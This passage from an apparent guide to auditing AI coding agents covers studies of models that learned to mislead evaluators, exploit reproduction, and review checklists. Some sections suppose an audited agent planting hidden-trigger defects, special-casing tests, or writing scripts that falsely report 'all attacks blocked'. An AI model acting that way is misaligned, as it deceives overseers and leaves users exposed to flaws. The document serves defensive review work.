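The increase was 24.1 points on questions with task-specific scoring and 18.3 points on programs, while the model's work became barely more correct. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

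Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though those tests weren't used in training. One passed four tests and fully convinced its evaluator, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing every benchmark test, its programs improved and misled people far less often.

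Later work has weakened the conclusion about training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them. The model that scored the answers didn't see the passage. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound persuasive but has little chance of learning to be right. They repeated the version with general scoring, using a newer model and giving both models the full passage, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of a realistic setup, since people with little time can't check long passages either.

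Chandna and colleagues examined the programming task less closely. About a third of the problem descriptions had been cut, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the experiments with people. The result is therefore doubtful evidence of what ordinary training does to a model, and both models were small and are now old. The result still shows that people who write a few simple tests accept many wrong programs of this kind, whatever caused the model to write them.

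Reviewers need tests that the model could not easily have anticipated, because code can pass a known test by special-casing it, which means producing the right answer for that input without following the general rule. For every example in the request or the existing tests, the reviewer can write a variant that follows the same rule with different values. If the code passes the originals and fails the variants, special-casing is a likely explanation. The model should not see these tests. If it sees a failure message and revises its work, the team should replace the failed test, since the revision may fix only that input.

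### Tests written by a second model

A second model can write tests much faster than a person can, but to be useful it must work from the specification. If it sees the code, it may copy the code's faults into the tests, as in the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues. However, the survey *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reports that 60% of the approaches that use a language model to generate expected results include the code of the function under test in the prompt.

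In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) had five models work out expected test results for ten real bugs from a Java library, using plain-language requirements without code or examples. The models' answers agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program's behaviour, though accuracy varied widely between models and bugs. The requirements were unusually helpful because Ma wrote each one by comparing the buggy code with its fix. A real specification may not mention the point where the code went wrong.

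Even a second model that has never seen the code may make the same mistake as the first. The classic evidence is a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programmers at two universities, without communicating, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Such shared failures make a majority vote among separately written programs less reliable than engineers had hoped. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) summarises the reasons for them as shared readings of an ambiguous specification, common design strategies and similar ways of reasoning.

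The effect can be large. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs gets a random half of the hard inputs wrong and everything else right. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of inputs. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs, or a hundred times as many. This happens without any copying between the programmers, because they found the same inputs difficult.

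A test's expected result is like a second program's answer for one input. If that result can only be "refuse" or "return the file", a second model that makes the same error as the first will write a test that the faulty code passes. For instance, both models might overlook links that lead outside the directory.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. It used five agent systems with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial screen of 200 random tests. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million further inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using a different agent helped only a little. Among programs with at least one failure, 65% of pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared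 with 55% of pairs from different agents.

The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but by their own analysis this one was an error in geometry that clearer wording might not have prevented. In another case, the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. Some programs differed from the reference implementation only because rounding affected the two methods differently, so a difference from a reference isn't always a defect.

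Majority voting still reduced failures because it removed errors made by only one program, though it left the errors that programs shared. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times.

It may be safest for reviewers to let the second model propose many inputs but to work out the expected results for the important ones themselves, because a wrong expected result can hide a defect, while a badly chosen input only wastes a little time.

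### Faults that tests rarely trigger

However good the expected results are, a test can only reveal a fault if its input triggers it. If a fault appears on a fraction *q* of inputs, then *n* random tests find it with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

A set of 1,000 random tests has a 9.5% chance of finding a fault that appears on one input in 10,000. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 tests. If all 1,000 tests pass, a reviewer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only faults that affect more than about 0.3% of inputs.

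Passing so many tests can be less reassuring than it looks. If 5% of the items in a queue had a fault this rare and the others had none, an item that passed 1,000 random tests would still have a 4.5% chance of being faulty. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, all 48 programs had passed 200 random tests, yet 21 later failed on at least one of the million inputs. A program that fails on 419 of every million inputs has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and even the worst program, which failed on about 1% of inputs, had a 12% chance.

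Choosing inputs with the rules of the problem in mind can work far better. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle with a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. One test with these points and a permitted radius of 6 exposes the geometrical mistake. Someone who asks what happens when three points lie almost in a line will quickly think of such a test.

Reviewers can use the same knowledge when generating inputs. Random letters would almost never produce a path to `marker.txt`, the file that the reviewer placed outside the directory. But if the generator joins two pieces chosen at random from `..`, `docs`, `public-old`, `report.pdf` and `marker.txt`, each name has a 1 in 25 chance of being `../marker.txt`, and 100 names have a 98% chance of including it.

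Boundary cases and random tests work for honest mistakes, which tend to occur near the limits in a specification. But a model that planted a defect could tie it to a value that no specification mentions, which boundary cases and any realistic number of random tests would be unlikely to hit. The reviewer can at least record which lines of the changed code the tests executed. A condition that never came true in thousands of tests may be harmless error handling, but it could also be a planted trigger, so the reviewer should read the unexecuted lines closely and write a test that makes the condition true. A trigger hidden inside an ordinary calculation would leave no unexecuted lines, so the reviewer would have to notice something in the code that raises a specific suspicion, then test it.

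## Reproducing a suspected exploit

A reviewer who suspects a particular fault can try to reproduce it instead of only weighing their argument against the agent's. For example, suppose an agent deletes a check and explains in a note that the caller validates the path, but the reviewer thinks the deletion exposes private files. If the reviewer then requests a file from outside the published directory and receives it, they have shown that the fault is real, however well reasoned the note is.

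The reviewer's tests came close to reproducing the exploit when `export.py` returned the file at `../../config`. However, they ran the program alone, and the service people use may have a web server in front of it that strips `..` from requests. The failed test is good evidence of a fault in the program, but a reproduction has to show the fault in the program as people run it.

### The steps

1. The reviewer writes the suspected fault as a prediction: a particular input will produce a particular result, which a sound version would not produce.
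2. They build an isolated copy of the unmodified target from the saved original, with the settings and surrounding software of the real system but no real data and no connection to other machines.
3. They write the trigger, meaning the input that should set off the fault, without the audited model's help.
4. They run it and record the exact input, the version and the result.
5. They repeat it on a version known to be sound.
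6. A second person repeats it on a fresh copy, working only from the written record.

For the file-serving change, the reviewer can reuse `marker.txt`, the file just outside the published directory, with a new random string in it. The finished record might look like this:

```
Prediction:   asked for ../marker.txt, the export page returns
              the string in /srv/marker.txt
Target:       saved original, hash checked, behind the same
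              web server and settings as the live service
Submitted:    string returned, 3 attempts out of 3
Old version:  request refused, 3 out of 3
Control:      both versions return report.pdf
Second run:   another reviewer, fresh copy, new string,
              same results
```

The reviewer needs the control request to show that both copies work, because a crashed server also fails to return the marker. Running the old version as well helps the reviewer interpret the result.

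| Submitted version | Old version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the string | Refuses | The change exposed the file |
| Returns the string | Returns the string | The fault is older than the change, or the copies are set up wrongly |
| Refuses | Refuses | This trigger does not produce the fault |
| Refuses | Returns the string | Someone has probably swapped the copies |

Developers can also turn a script that triggers a flaw into a permanent test for the fix. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data transfer program curl, asks people who report security flaws to include a script that his team can run. If a report doesn't include a script, the team has to write one.

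### Demonstrations that mislead

React2Shell shows why the target has to be unmodified. This flaw in the server side of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, had the highest possible severity score. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, recounts reporting it privately on 29 November 2025. The developers released a fix on 3 December, and supposed demonstrations of the flaw spread within hours. Many of them worked only if the website's developer had deliberately let visitors call dangerous functions, such as one that runs commands on the server, which would make a site unsafe even without React2Shell.

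An equivalent demonstration for the file-serving change would replace `export.py` with a short script that passes every name straight to `serve_file`. The marker would come back, but the leak would be partly due to the script, since the real `export.py` might check the name first.

An invalid demonstration can also make a vulnerable system look safe. The React2Shell demonstrations failed on ordinary websites, which did not expose the dangerous functions, and Davidson worried that people would conclude from this that their sites were not affected. Scans led to the opposite mistake. Some hosting companies had added protections that worked while the software was running, so a scan could find a vulnerable version on a site that attackers could not exploit. People sent such results to companies that pay for reports of flaws, and Davidson thought many of them might be false alarms.

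*React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025) describes how VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits, manually reviewed the public demonstrations. By noon on 10 December, its staff had approved 128 and blocked 127. Almost all the early demonstrations were useless AI-generated code, until somebody published a working one on the afternoon of 4 December. The blocked demonstrations include broken code, malicious code and tests against altered targets, so the count does not show how common each problem was.

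A demonstration may also show real behaviour that does no harm. In the file-serving example, a request for `docs/../report.pdf` contains the suspicious `..` and returns a file, but anyone may read that file. The predicted result therefore has to be one that the specification forbids.

The third kind of misleading demonstration prints its own success message. A model can write a script that sends a request and prints "leak confirmed" regardless of what comes back. An audited agent has more reason to supply a script that tries a few attacks and prints "all attacks blocked", which makes the change look safe. Since either message is only the model's own account, the reviewer can keep the input from the script, discard the rest, and send the input to their own copy of the system with their own tools.

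The random string in `marker.txt` guards against an exploit that only appears to work. The reviewer creates the string after the model has finished, because a script could print a string the model had already seen without reading the file. To print the new string, the script has to read the file or guess 16 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. The chance of guessing correctly is about one in 18 billion billion.

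Some faults have a ready-made signal of this kind. AddressSanitizer, for example, watches a running program and stops it when it uses memory it should not. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that such tools make memory faults particularly easy to verify. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, every one turned out to be real. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automated bug-finding systems, systems similarly proved a vulnerability by submitting an input that triggered it. No general tool can recognise a leaked file in this way, because the program is supposed to return files, so the reviewer has to rely on the marker.

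### What curl's maintainers found

In the first half of 2025, about 20% of the security reports sent to curl were worthless AI text, and only about 5% of all reports described a genuine vulnerability, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. The project had paid rewards for genuine reports since 2019, but it ended them on 1 February 2026 because it was receiving so many bad ones. His later post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16% by April, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

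Stenberg attributes this recovery to better tools, not to a stricter demand for proof. Asked on a social network what the project had done, he answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" (bagder, 2026). Better models were producing better reports. They also made it easier to write a reproducer, which used to be a difficult part of reporting a flaw and, Stenberg remarks, now takes a prompt or two. Including a reproducer is therefore weaker evidence of careful work than it once was, and somebody still has to run it.

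In May 2026, curl received a report made with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws. The report listed five vulnerabilities that the model called "confirmed" after rereading the source code. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) recounts that the curl team accepted one after several hours of work. Of the other four, three described limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned, and one was an ordinary bug.

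In November, Anthropic's automated scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only five were what the service claimed. Stenberg describes the reported problems as more theoretical than the ones users run into, and says some are unlikely to cause trouble in practice. The fix suggested for the completely wrong finding would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding warned about.

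Ordinary reports identified real problems less often. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of them described bugs that were not vulnerabilities. If another 15–16% described vulnerabilities, the April rate, then roughly 40% identified no fault, compared with 9% of the scanner's findings. Reproducers may explain part of this difference, but so may the model and the way Anthropic ran it. Curl had also become stricter about what it called a vulnerability, which moved some findings from the first row of the table to the second.

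### Human checks on Mythos Preview's findings

In the process that Carlini and colleagues describe, the model reads a program's code, runs the program to check for suspected faults, and writes a report with steps for reproducing any fault it finds. Another copy of the model then judges whether the fault is real and interesting. Human experts see only the faults that pass these stages. They start by reproducing the fault and reassessing its severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's effort to secure widely used software.

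By 22 May 2026, six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical severity. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and as serious as the model had rated them. The reviewers therefore rejected 165 findings as false and judged another 493 to be real but less serious than rated. As with curl, the model was better at finding faults than at judging their severity.

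Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidate bugs of all severities. Anthropic sends the most severe findings for checking first, so the unreviewed ones may contain a different share of false reports.

Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the security firm confirms it, even if the program's maintainers later decide that the fault is in code nobody can normally reach or falls outside the program's security guarantees. The company acknowledges that the firms can make mistakes, and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

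Garrity (2026), who also works for VulnCheck, is more sceptical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* questions the claim that over 90% of the findings were real, because Anthropic's public ledger in September listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. But another 2,096 findings were with maintainers and still awaiting a fix, and a finding can be withdrawn even if the fault was real, which weakens the comparison. Anthropic's dashboard also counted 421 patched findings, more than twice as many as the ledger.

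Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more persuasive. Among findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Carlini and colleagues had reported much closer agreement in April, when hired experts chose exactly the same severity level as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers know better than outside experts how people use their software, and the two samples contained different findings. If the experts saw the model's rating first, that could also have brought their ratings closer to it.

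### Fewer false alarms and possibly more misses

All these figures concern faults that somebody had already reported. They suggest that trying to reproduce a claim, together with expert judgement, can remove false reports, although none of the sources compares the same reports with and without reproduction. They do not show that reproduction helps people find more of the existing faults. By late 2026, curl had 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for that year (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), as many as the reward programme had produced between 2019 and mid-2025. But far more people were searching, with better tools, and nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain.

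The reports also differ from an agent's note in purpose. A person or model reports a flaw to show that code is dangerous, so the usual error is a false alarm. The error to worry about in a coding agent's note is a missed flaw, because the note is meant to show that the agent's own change is safe.

A team that requires a reproduction before every rejection could lower its catch rate. In the earlier queue of 1,000 flagged items, reviewers reject 25 of 50 defective items and 250 of 950 sound ones. Suppose they can reproduce 60% of the real faults they suspect and never appear to reproduce a false one. If they accept everything they cannot reproduce, all 250 false alarms disappear, but so do 10 of the 25 catches. The catch rate falls from 50% to 30%, so the rule is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than 25 false alarms. Escalating the 260 unreproduced items would avoid this loss but create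 more work for somebody else.

Reproduction could raise the catch rate if it stopped reviewers from dropping correct suspicions. In the earlier example of a locked first verdict, reviewers withdrew five correct rejections after reading the model's account. If they had first tried to reproduce those five faults and succeeded with three (60%), they would probably have kept those three rejections, raising the catch rate from 40% to 46%. A note that "the caller validates the path" is unlikely to reassure a reviewer who has just seen the marker come back. The benefit is plausible, but these numbers are invented.

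Good reproductions speed up the response to a serious flaw. On 15 September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported a fault in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The report included a complete, ready-to-run copy of the vulnerable system. According to daniel.haxx.se, curl's team confirmed the fault within hours and moved its next release forward by two weeks.

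### After a failed attempt

If the marker does not come back, the reviewer has learned something, but less than it may seem. Suppose that a suspected fault has a 20% chance of being real, and that the method reproduces 60% of real faults and no false ones. Among 1,000 such suspicions, 200 are real. The reviewer reproduces 120 of them and fails with the other 80, as well as with all 800 false suspicions. A failed attempt therefore leaves a chance of

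80 / (80 + 800) = 9.1%

that the fault is real. The item is about half as suspicious as before, which is far from clearing it.

For a starting probability *p* and a success rate *s* on real faults, the chance that remains is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*].

| Share of real faults the method reproduces | Chance of a real fault after a failed attempt, from 20% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% |
| 30% | 14.9% |
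| 60% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

A failed attempt would leave less than a 1% chance that the fault is real only if the method reproduced about 96% of real faults. A second attempt with a method that reproduces 60% would reduce the chance from 9.1% to 3.8%, but only if its success did not depend on why the first attempt failed. Sending the same request again, or asking a colleague to use the same trigger, adds almost no evidence. A new attempt should change something that could have caused the failure, such as the trigger, the settings or the route into the program.

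The calculation also assumes that a fault that doesn't exist never appears to reproduce. If misleading demonstrations made 2% of false suspicions appear to reproduce, a successful attempt would mean only an 88% chance that the fault was real. Reviewers use the unmodified target and the comparison with the old version to keep this rate close to zero.

Success depends heavily on who is trying. Carlini and colleagues asked two models to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The flaws were real, so Opus's failures reflected its own limits. A reviewer only needs to trigger the fault, which is much easier than building a working attack. Still, a failed attempt by someone unfamiliar with the program is weak evidence that the fault doesn't exist.

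The test environment can also affect the result. Whether an attack on the severe curl flaw can run code depends on the machine's version of Linux, supporting libraries and list of security certificates. The most likely result is a crash, which a reviewer who predicted only that the server's code would run could wrongly record as a failure. For the file-serving change, web browsers tidy up addresses that contain `..` before sending them, so a reviewer who types the request into the address bar may never test the fault. The reviewer can check the server's log to see what request arrived.

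Some faults appear only when the input has an exact value. In the video program FFmpeg, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old fault that appears only when a single frame has 65,536 slices. The program numbers the slices, and the last number is also the one it uses to mean "no slice here". Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, and even a test with 60,000 would not have triggered the fault. Years of automated testing with random files had missed it, but someone who notices in the code that the number has two meanings can calculate the trigger.

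A reviewer who fails to reproduce an exploit should therefore record the result as "not reproduced", never "safe", and list what they tried. They can still reject the change on other grounds. For example, if they cannot make `serve_file` leak but also cannot establish that every caller validates the path, it takes little effort to ask the agent to restore the deleted check.

### Defects that cannot be reproduced

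Reproduction works when a defect causes behaviour that the reviewer can trigger and recognise. An agent's analysis of a company's sales might contain only correct figures but still mislead by leaving out the worst quarter. Repeating the calculation would give the same answer, because the defect is in the choice of data. The reviewer would have to go back to the question and the original records to decide what the analysis should have included.

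A planted fault may depend on a trigger that nobody can guess, such as a long secret value in a request. Attempts to reproduce the exploit will then almost always fail, so a failed attempt should not reduce the reviewer's suspicion. If the reviewer can see the condition in the code, they can force it to be true in a separate copy and observe what happens. Because this changes the target, the reviewer must record the result only as evidence of what the hidden code would do once triggered.

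Running code won't expose a weak method of protecting passwords, because the method gives the right output every time and is unsafe only because an attacker could undo it. To spot the weakness, the reviewer needs to know which methods experts consider secure. Past actions can also be hard to reproduce. If the system has changed since an agent ran a command, running it again may not show what it did to files that no longer exist. The reviewer then depends on backups and on records that the agent could not edit.

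## Checklists and review forms

A reviewer can only reproduce a fault they already suspect, and the agent's note influences what they suspect. The note about `serve_file` mentions the caller, so a reviewer who distrusts it will probably look at the callers. It gives them no reason to check whether the service still records attempts to read private files. A checklist written without reference to the note can prompt checks like this one. It should help most with omissions, because nothing on the screen shows that a safeguard is missing.

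### Items that require evidence

Many checklists consist of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the program validate file paths?" A reviewer who has seen the comment "path already validated upstream" can answer yes without opening another file. The agent's claim then appears on the form as if it were the reviewer's own finding. An item that requires evidence makes this harder:

```
Yes or no:  Does the program validate file paths?
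            [x] yes   [ ] no

Evidence:   For each caller, which line stops a name from
            leading outside /srv/public?
            download.py   line 39
            preview.py    line 86
            export.py     none found
```

The evidence entered on a review form can be a line number, the result of a test the reviewer ran, or a source that the audited model did not supply. A second person can check any of these quickly, but can't verify a ticked box with nothing to support it. The form should accept "none found" and "could not establish". Otherwise, a reviewer who has to enter a line number may enter the most plausible one nearby.

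### A checklist for the file-serving change

To write the list, someone who has not read the agent's account asks what harm a file-serving function could do, then turns each harm into a question with a definite answer. For `serve_file`, that might produce nine items:

| | Possible harm | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A visitor reads a private file | For each caller, which line keeps the name inside `/srv/public`? | File and line, or "none found" |
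| 2 | A visitor reaches the function by an overlooked route | What else can call `serve_file`, for example under another name? | The searches, with their results |
| 3 | The live service leaks a file despite the checks in the code | What does each page return for `../marker.txt`, `/srv/marker.txt` and `link.txt`? | The responses |
| 4 | A safeguard disappears | Which checks did the change delete, and what now does the job of each? | Old line and new line, or "nothing" |
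| 5 | Visitors lose access to public files | What do the old and new versions return for `report.pdf` and `docs/../report.pdf`? | Both sets of responses |
| 6 | An error message reveals how the server is organised | What does a visitor see after requesting a file that does not exist? | The text of the response |
| 7 | An attack goes unnoticed | What does the service's log contain after the requests in item 3? | The log lines, or "nothing" |
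| 8 | The agent changes something nobody requested | Which changed lines have nothing to do with simplifying `serve_file`? | Line numbers from the full list of changes |
| 9 | A harm that this list omits | What is the worst thing a visitor could do that items 1–8 would miss? | One input, with its result |

Items 1 and 3 overlap on purpose, one by reading the code and the other by running it. If the reviewer finds no validation in `export.py` but the marker does not come back, something else is blocking the request, and they need to find out what. Item 7 covers a side effect that the note omits. The old function raised an error when it rejected a path, and the service may have logged that error. The new function accepts every path, so a successful attack may leave no warning.

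A checklist derived from the agent's summary would be much narrower. "Was the deleted check redundant?" and "Is behaviour unchanged?" are reasonable questions, but they cover only what the agent included in its summary.

The reviewer should complete the list before locking a first verdict, but the form need not fix the order. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed expert reviewers reviewing real changes and found that they use opportunistic strategies to understand and evaluate the code. A reviewer who spots something at item 4 should be able to pursue it immediately.

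### Experiments with checklists

The most relevant experiment found a large benefit from telling people what to look for and no clear further benefit from a checklist. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review a 160-line Java change for registering users on a website. Most (71%) had at least three years of professional development experience. The change contained two security faults. It wrote users' login details to a log file after a database error, and it protected passwords with MD5, an insecure method.

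One group received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security, and two of these also received a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 items, selected and adapted from a widely used security guide, and the other's had seven, all relevant to the change. Both checklists included items that pointed towards the two faults, and participants answered each item yes, no or irrelevant.

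| Group | People | Found the log fault | Found the MD5 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Told to focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 people is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues describe people who focused on security as eight times more likely to find a fault. That figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of finding a fault divided by the chance of missing it. People without the instruction to focus on security found 12% of the faults and the other three groups found 54%, a rate about four and a half times as high.

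This is still a very large effect for one instruction. Participants who had not received it often said they had focused on other things, such as the structure of the code, and one assumed there would be a separate security assessment. An audit may gain less from such an instruction, because a reviewer of flagged items already knows that something looked suspicious. But a flag such as "unusual change" does not identify the kind of harm, and adding "look for ways a visitor could read private files" takes almost no effort.

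The result for checklists is less certain than it looks in the table. The share of people who found the MD5 fault was seven points higher with the seven-item list than with the instruction alone, but with 41 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 points lower to about 28 points higher. The experiment measured only whether people found the two faults, so it cannot show whether the instruction or the lists increased false alarms.

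Participants' comments help explain why the checklists did not do more. Many who missed the MD5 fault lacked the knowledge to answer the relevant item. "I estimated during the review that it was a good choice", one wrote. A yes-or-no item cannot correct that belief, but an item such as "Name the method that protects passwords, and a current source that recommends it" might, because the reviewer would have to look for the source. A few participants searched for more information after reading the checklist, including one who looked up how strong MD5 was. Others said the checklist had made them check the code again. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 considered it helpful, though ten said they could have found the faults without it.

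Earlier experiments that Braz and colleagues review had mixed results. In one by Oladele and Adedayo, students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms as students without one. Akinola and Osofisan found no significant difference in a similar comparison, and two experiments on reviewing written software requirements also showed no significant difference.

*Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists* (Strickroth, 2026) also measured time. It analysed 622 peer reviews of Java homework from an introductory programming course in Munich. For each task, the system randomly gave reviewers test results, a model solution, a checklist or no support. The first two columns of figures come from the four tasks where tests could show whether a program worked, and the times come from all six.

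| Support | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 7% | 169 seconds |
| Test results | 38% | 2% | 231 seconds |
| Model solution | 30% | 11% | 269 seconds |
| Checklist | 45% | 11% | 286 seconds |

Student reviewers with a checklist had the highest catch rate but took about 70% longer than those without support. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The comparison is also uneven because no one used a checklist on the first task, which supplied almost half of the reviews. With every kind of support, most students gave their own assessments the highest confidence rating.

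Some checklist items were too broad to guide reviewers. For example, "The ISBN validity checks are correct and cover all cases" covers most of what the reviewer had to find out. Even a reviewer who answers such an item honestly gets no help with the hard part of the task.

None of these experiments compared yes-or-no items with items that require evidence. The nearest result is exploratory. Students who downloaded the files, which let them run the program, rejected 71% of the faulty work and raised no false alarms, while those who did not download them rejected 32%. Only 35 reviews involved a download, and these students may have been more careful or more skilled, but the result favours items that reviewers can answer only by running something.

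Instructions can also describe how to work instead of what to look for. *Explicit Programming Strategies* (2019) gave some developers step-by-step strategies and let others work in their own way. On a debugging task, those with a strategy got significantly further in finding the fault. On a design task, they wrote significantly more tests but did not meet significantly more of the requirements. The study covered programming, not review, but the design result illustrates the risk that people using a form will produce more of what it requires without getting a better result.

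### The effort of disagreeing

A form also determines how much work each verdict takes. On many forms, accepting takes one click, while rejecting opens boxes for a reason, a severity rating and a proposed fix. A tired reviewer with a mild doubt can avoid the extra work by accepting.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker judged whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen all the values themselves so they could control the errors.

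The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the workers had to type the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong. The first three values were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 payment, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, where four values were wrong.

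Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer values. They accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics.

The duty to correct was therefore not simply harmful. If it lowered the catch rate by *c* points and the false alarm rate by *f* points, the change in accuracy over four wrong values and three correct ones was

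(3*f* − 4*c*) / 7 = 2,

so a loss of 3 points in the catch rate, for example, would imply a fall of almost 9 points in the false alarm rate. People who had to find the right value may sometimes have discovered that the AI's value was right after all. But a reviewer who knows that something is wrong may be unable to say what the right answer is, and a duty to supply it discourages them from reporting the problem. When a miss does much more damage than a false alarm, that is a bad trade.

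Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct the ones it rejects. For code, the reviewer's form should likewise leave the repair to somebody else. It can go further and attach the main burden of proof to acceptance:

| Verdict | A common form | A better form |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | One click | Evidence for every item |
| Reject | Reason, severity and proposed fix | The item that failed, with evidence |
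| Escalate | A written request to a manager | The item the reviewer could not answer |

A better review form lets the reviewer reject a change as soon as one item fails, so rejecting takes less work than accepting. This will probably add false alarms, and if they take too much time, a team can require reviewers to complete every item whatever the verdict. Reviewers should be able to reject a change without reproducing the problem, using a note such as "`export.py` passes the name on, and I found no check."

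The other two changes made no clear difference. Workers who had just seen three wrong values in a row were no better at catching later ones, and the chance of a bonus did not improve accuracy. Many workers may have thought the bonus was out of reach, since only the top tenth could win it.

The conditions for a correct value, such as covering the whole company, were at the bottom of every screen. Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of values that failed those conditions. That last figure may depend on a single difficult table. Even so, people evidently don't always apply a rule they can see. A checklist item that required them to quote the words showing that a figure covers the whole company would at least have made them look for those words.

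### Warnings to distrust the model

In the emissions experiment, the best predictor of people's performance was their existing opinion of AI. Among the 1,230 workers who had completed a survey about AI a week earlier, those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall. This doesn't show that a warning on the review form would produce the same scepticism.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of sales data that a language model had written, and encouraged them to be sceptical. Every task carried a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. The participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words and list any shortcomings, and the three best performers received $6 on top of the basic $8.

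Participants did not catch any of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. Noticing many of the flaws required no technical knowledge. In one task, the AI had to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Participants were worse at noticing omissions than errors. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, although they worked in marketing.

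A second survey of 18 people presented the analyses as separate steps, sometimes with two alternatives to each step. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the single price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. On four other tasks, people with alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were too small to establish which format is better, but the single-price result suggests that dividing an account into steps can help people notice a simple gap, and that extra technical material can make it easier to miss.

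Every group received warnings, so the experiment cannot show how much the warnings helped. It does show that people can miss most mistakes even when they have been warned, offered a reward and asked directly to find them. The participants also had less to go on than a code reviewer, because they saw only an explanation of the analysis, not the code, and had almost nothing to check the explanation against.

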